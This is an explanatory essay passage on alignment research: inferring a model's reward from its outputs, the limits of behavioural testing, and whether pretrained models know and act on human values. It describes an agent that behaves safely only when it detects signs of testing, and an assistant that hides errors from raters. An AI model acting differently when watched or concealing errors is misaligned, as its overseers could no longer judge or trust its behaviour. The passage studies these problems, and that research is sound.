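Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used a known reward to train the models to write less toxic text. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from before the training, and searched for a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher by a margin. The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from harmless comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Training the smaller model again on its inferred reward cut the share of toxic output from 5.6% to 4.1%, about the same as the original reward achieved.

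For the smaller model, the search produced eight candidate rewards that separated the comments about equally well, but some punished toxic text heavily while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is an obstacle for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model has. The researchers also knew to look for toxicity and sorted the examples accordingly, so the test doesn't show that the method would find an objective nobody suspected.

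Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to narrow the set of candidate rewards by focusing on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They require a wider margin on these pairs, which excludes some rewards that would otherwise fit. This helps only if the true reward also separates those pairs clearly, and they concede that their method may treat a real near-tie as an error.

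On text from a 410-million-parameter model, their method raised the F1 score, a measure of classification that counts both misses and false alarms, from 0.760 to 0.802. In a separate test, retraining a model on the inferred reward reduced toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for a reward from the standard method and 4% for the true reward. But the version with the best F1 score was among the furthest from the true reward. It scored 0.822 on a form of the STARC distance, compared with 0.709 for the standard method. According to the paper's text, this version had the smallest distance, but in the paper's table of results the smallest, 0.628, belongs to a version that used the correct labels to find the difficult pairs and had an F1 score of only 0.757.

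### Models that may recognise tests

These studies assume that a model acts the same whether or not someone is studying it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops this assumption. In one example, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have a bridge lined with guardrails, but in real use half the layouts have no guardrails. One agent always avoids the lava. Another agent's objective also includes saving steps, so it takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both behave identically in every test, so nobody could tell from the tests which objective an agent has.

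The general theorem applies to any finite set of tests and any model that can respond to signs that it is being tested. If two possible objectives produce the same behaviour in every test and different behaviour elsewhere, the tests cannot tell them apart. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, so the argument depends mainly on whether the condition holds. Santos-Grueiro defends it by pointing out that tests cover only a small part of what a language model might encounter, and that they have regularities a model can pick up without any intention to deceive. Repeating the same kind of test more often would not help.

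Making tests resemble real use would limit how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two. Santos-Grueiro proves that the chance of any response can differ by at most √(2I), where I measures how much information the model receives about whether it is being tested or used. If I is 0.01, in natural-logarithm units, the difference is at most 14 percentage points. Tests can still reveal bad behaviour or, if none appears, rule out objectives that would have produced it, so Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that they are useless. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish between the remaining objectives, but researchers would first have to establish what the model's internal features mean.

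### Whether pretrained models already know what people value

Before RLHF, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human text in a stage called pretraining. Some researchers think this stage already teaches models much of what they need to learn about human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso as saying that models come out of pretraining understanding human values "fairly innately". It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining.

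*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that pretrained models already have many of the abilities that later training seems to add, so that the main difficulty is drawing them out reliably. If so, pretraining might supply the normative assumptions that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann's analyst sees what people do but has no guide to what it means. Human writing offers plenty of guidance, since people write about regretting cigarettes, make excuses for friends who are late and call their own purchases stupid. A model that predicts these remarks well has probably captured much of what people agree on about wishes and mistakes, and could apply it to a smoker or to a student with a late paper.

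The results from Horter and colleagues' judge are some evidence for this view. They never trained it on the right answers, yet after the small correction for each type of bias, it identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. But these were textbook biases, which probably appeared in the judge's training text. Trusting text as a guide to values is also a normative assumption. People write to impress others and to justify themselves. For example, a smoker in denial may write that he enjoys every cigarette.

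Knowing what people value is also different from acting on it. RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters prefer, and understanding people is as useful for pleasing raters as for serving them. In the installation example, an assistant that understood the rater perfectly could work out which errors to hide.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured a gap of this kind. They took 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and wrote possible actions that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. When they named a value and asked four language models to pick the action that fitted it, the models were right 88.7% of the time. All four did slightly worse when asked to act as a person who held that value. Across ten models, the values a model endorsed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those behind its own choices in the dilemmas.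 The correlation for 47 people was 0.41, so people show the gap too. The dilemmas were multiple-choice questions, and answering those is different from acting in a real situation.

The ten models made almost identical choices, which closely matched the average of the 47 people's choices. But the people differed widely, and some had nearly opposite priorities. A model that has learned the average may therefore be wrong about the person using it, as the college chatbot was about low-income students.

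Garriga-Alonso expects the remaining errors to be manageable, because AI improves gradually and developers can fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees in the same article that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he called the work at that time alignment "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to fail once models are far more capable than people. Raters would then often be unable to check the work they were judging, like the user with the empty log.
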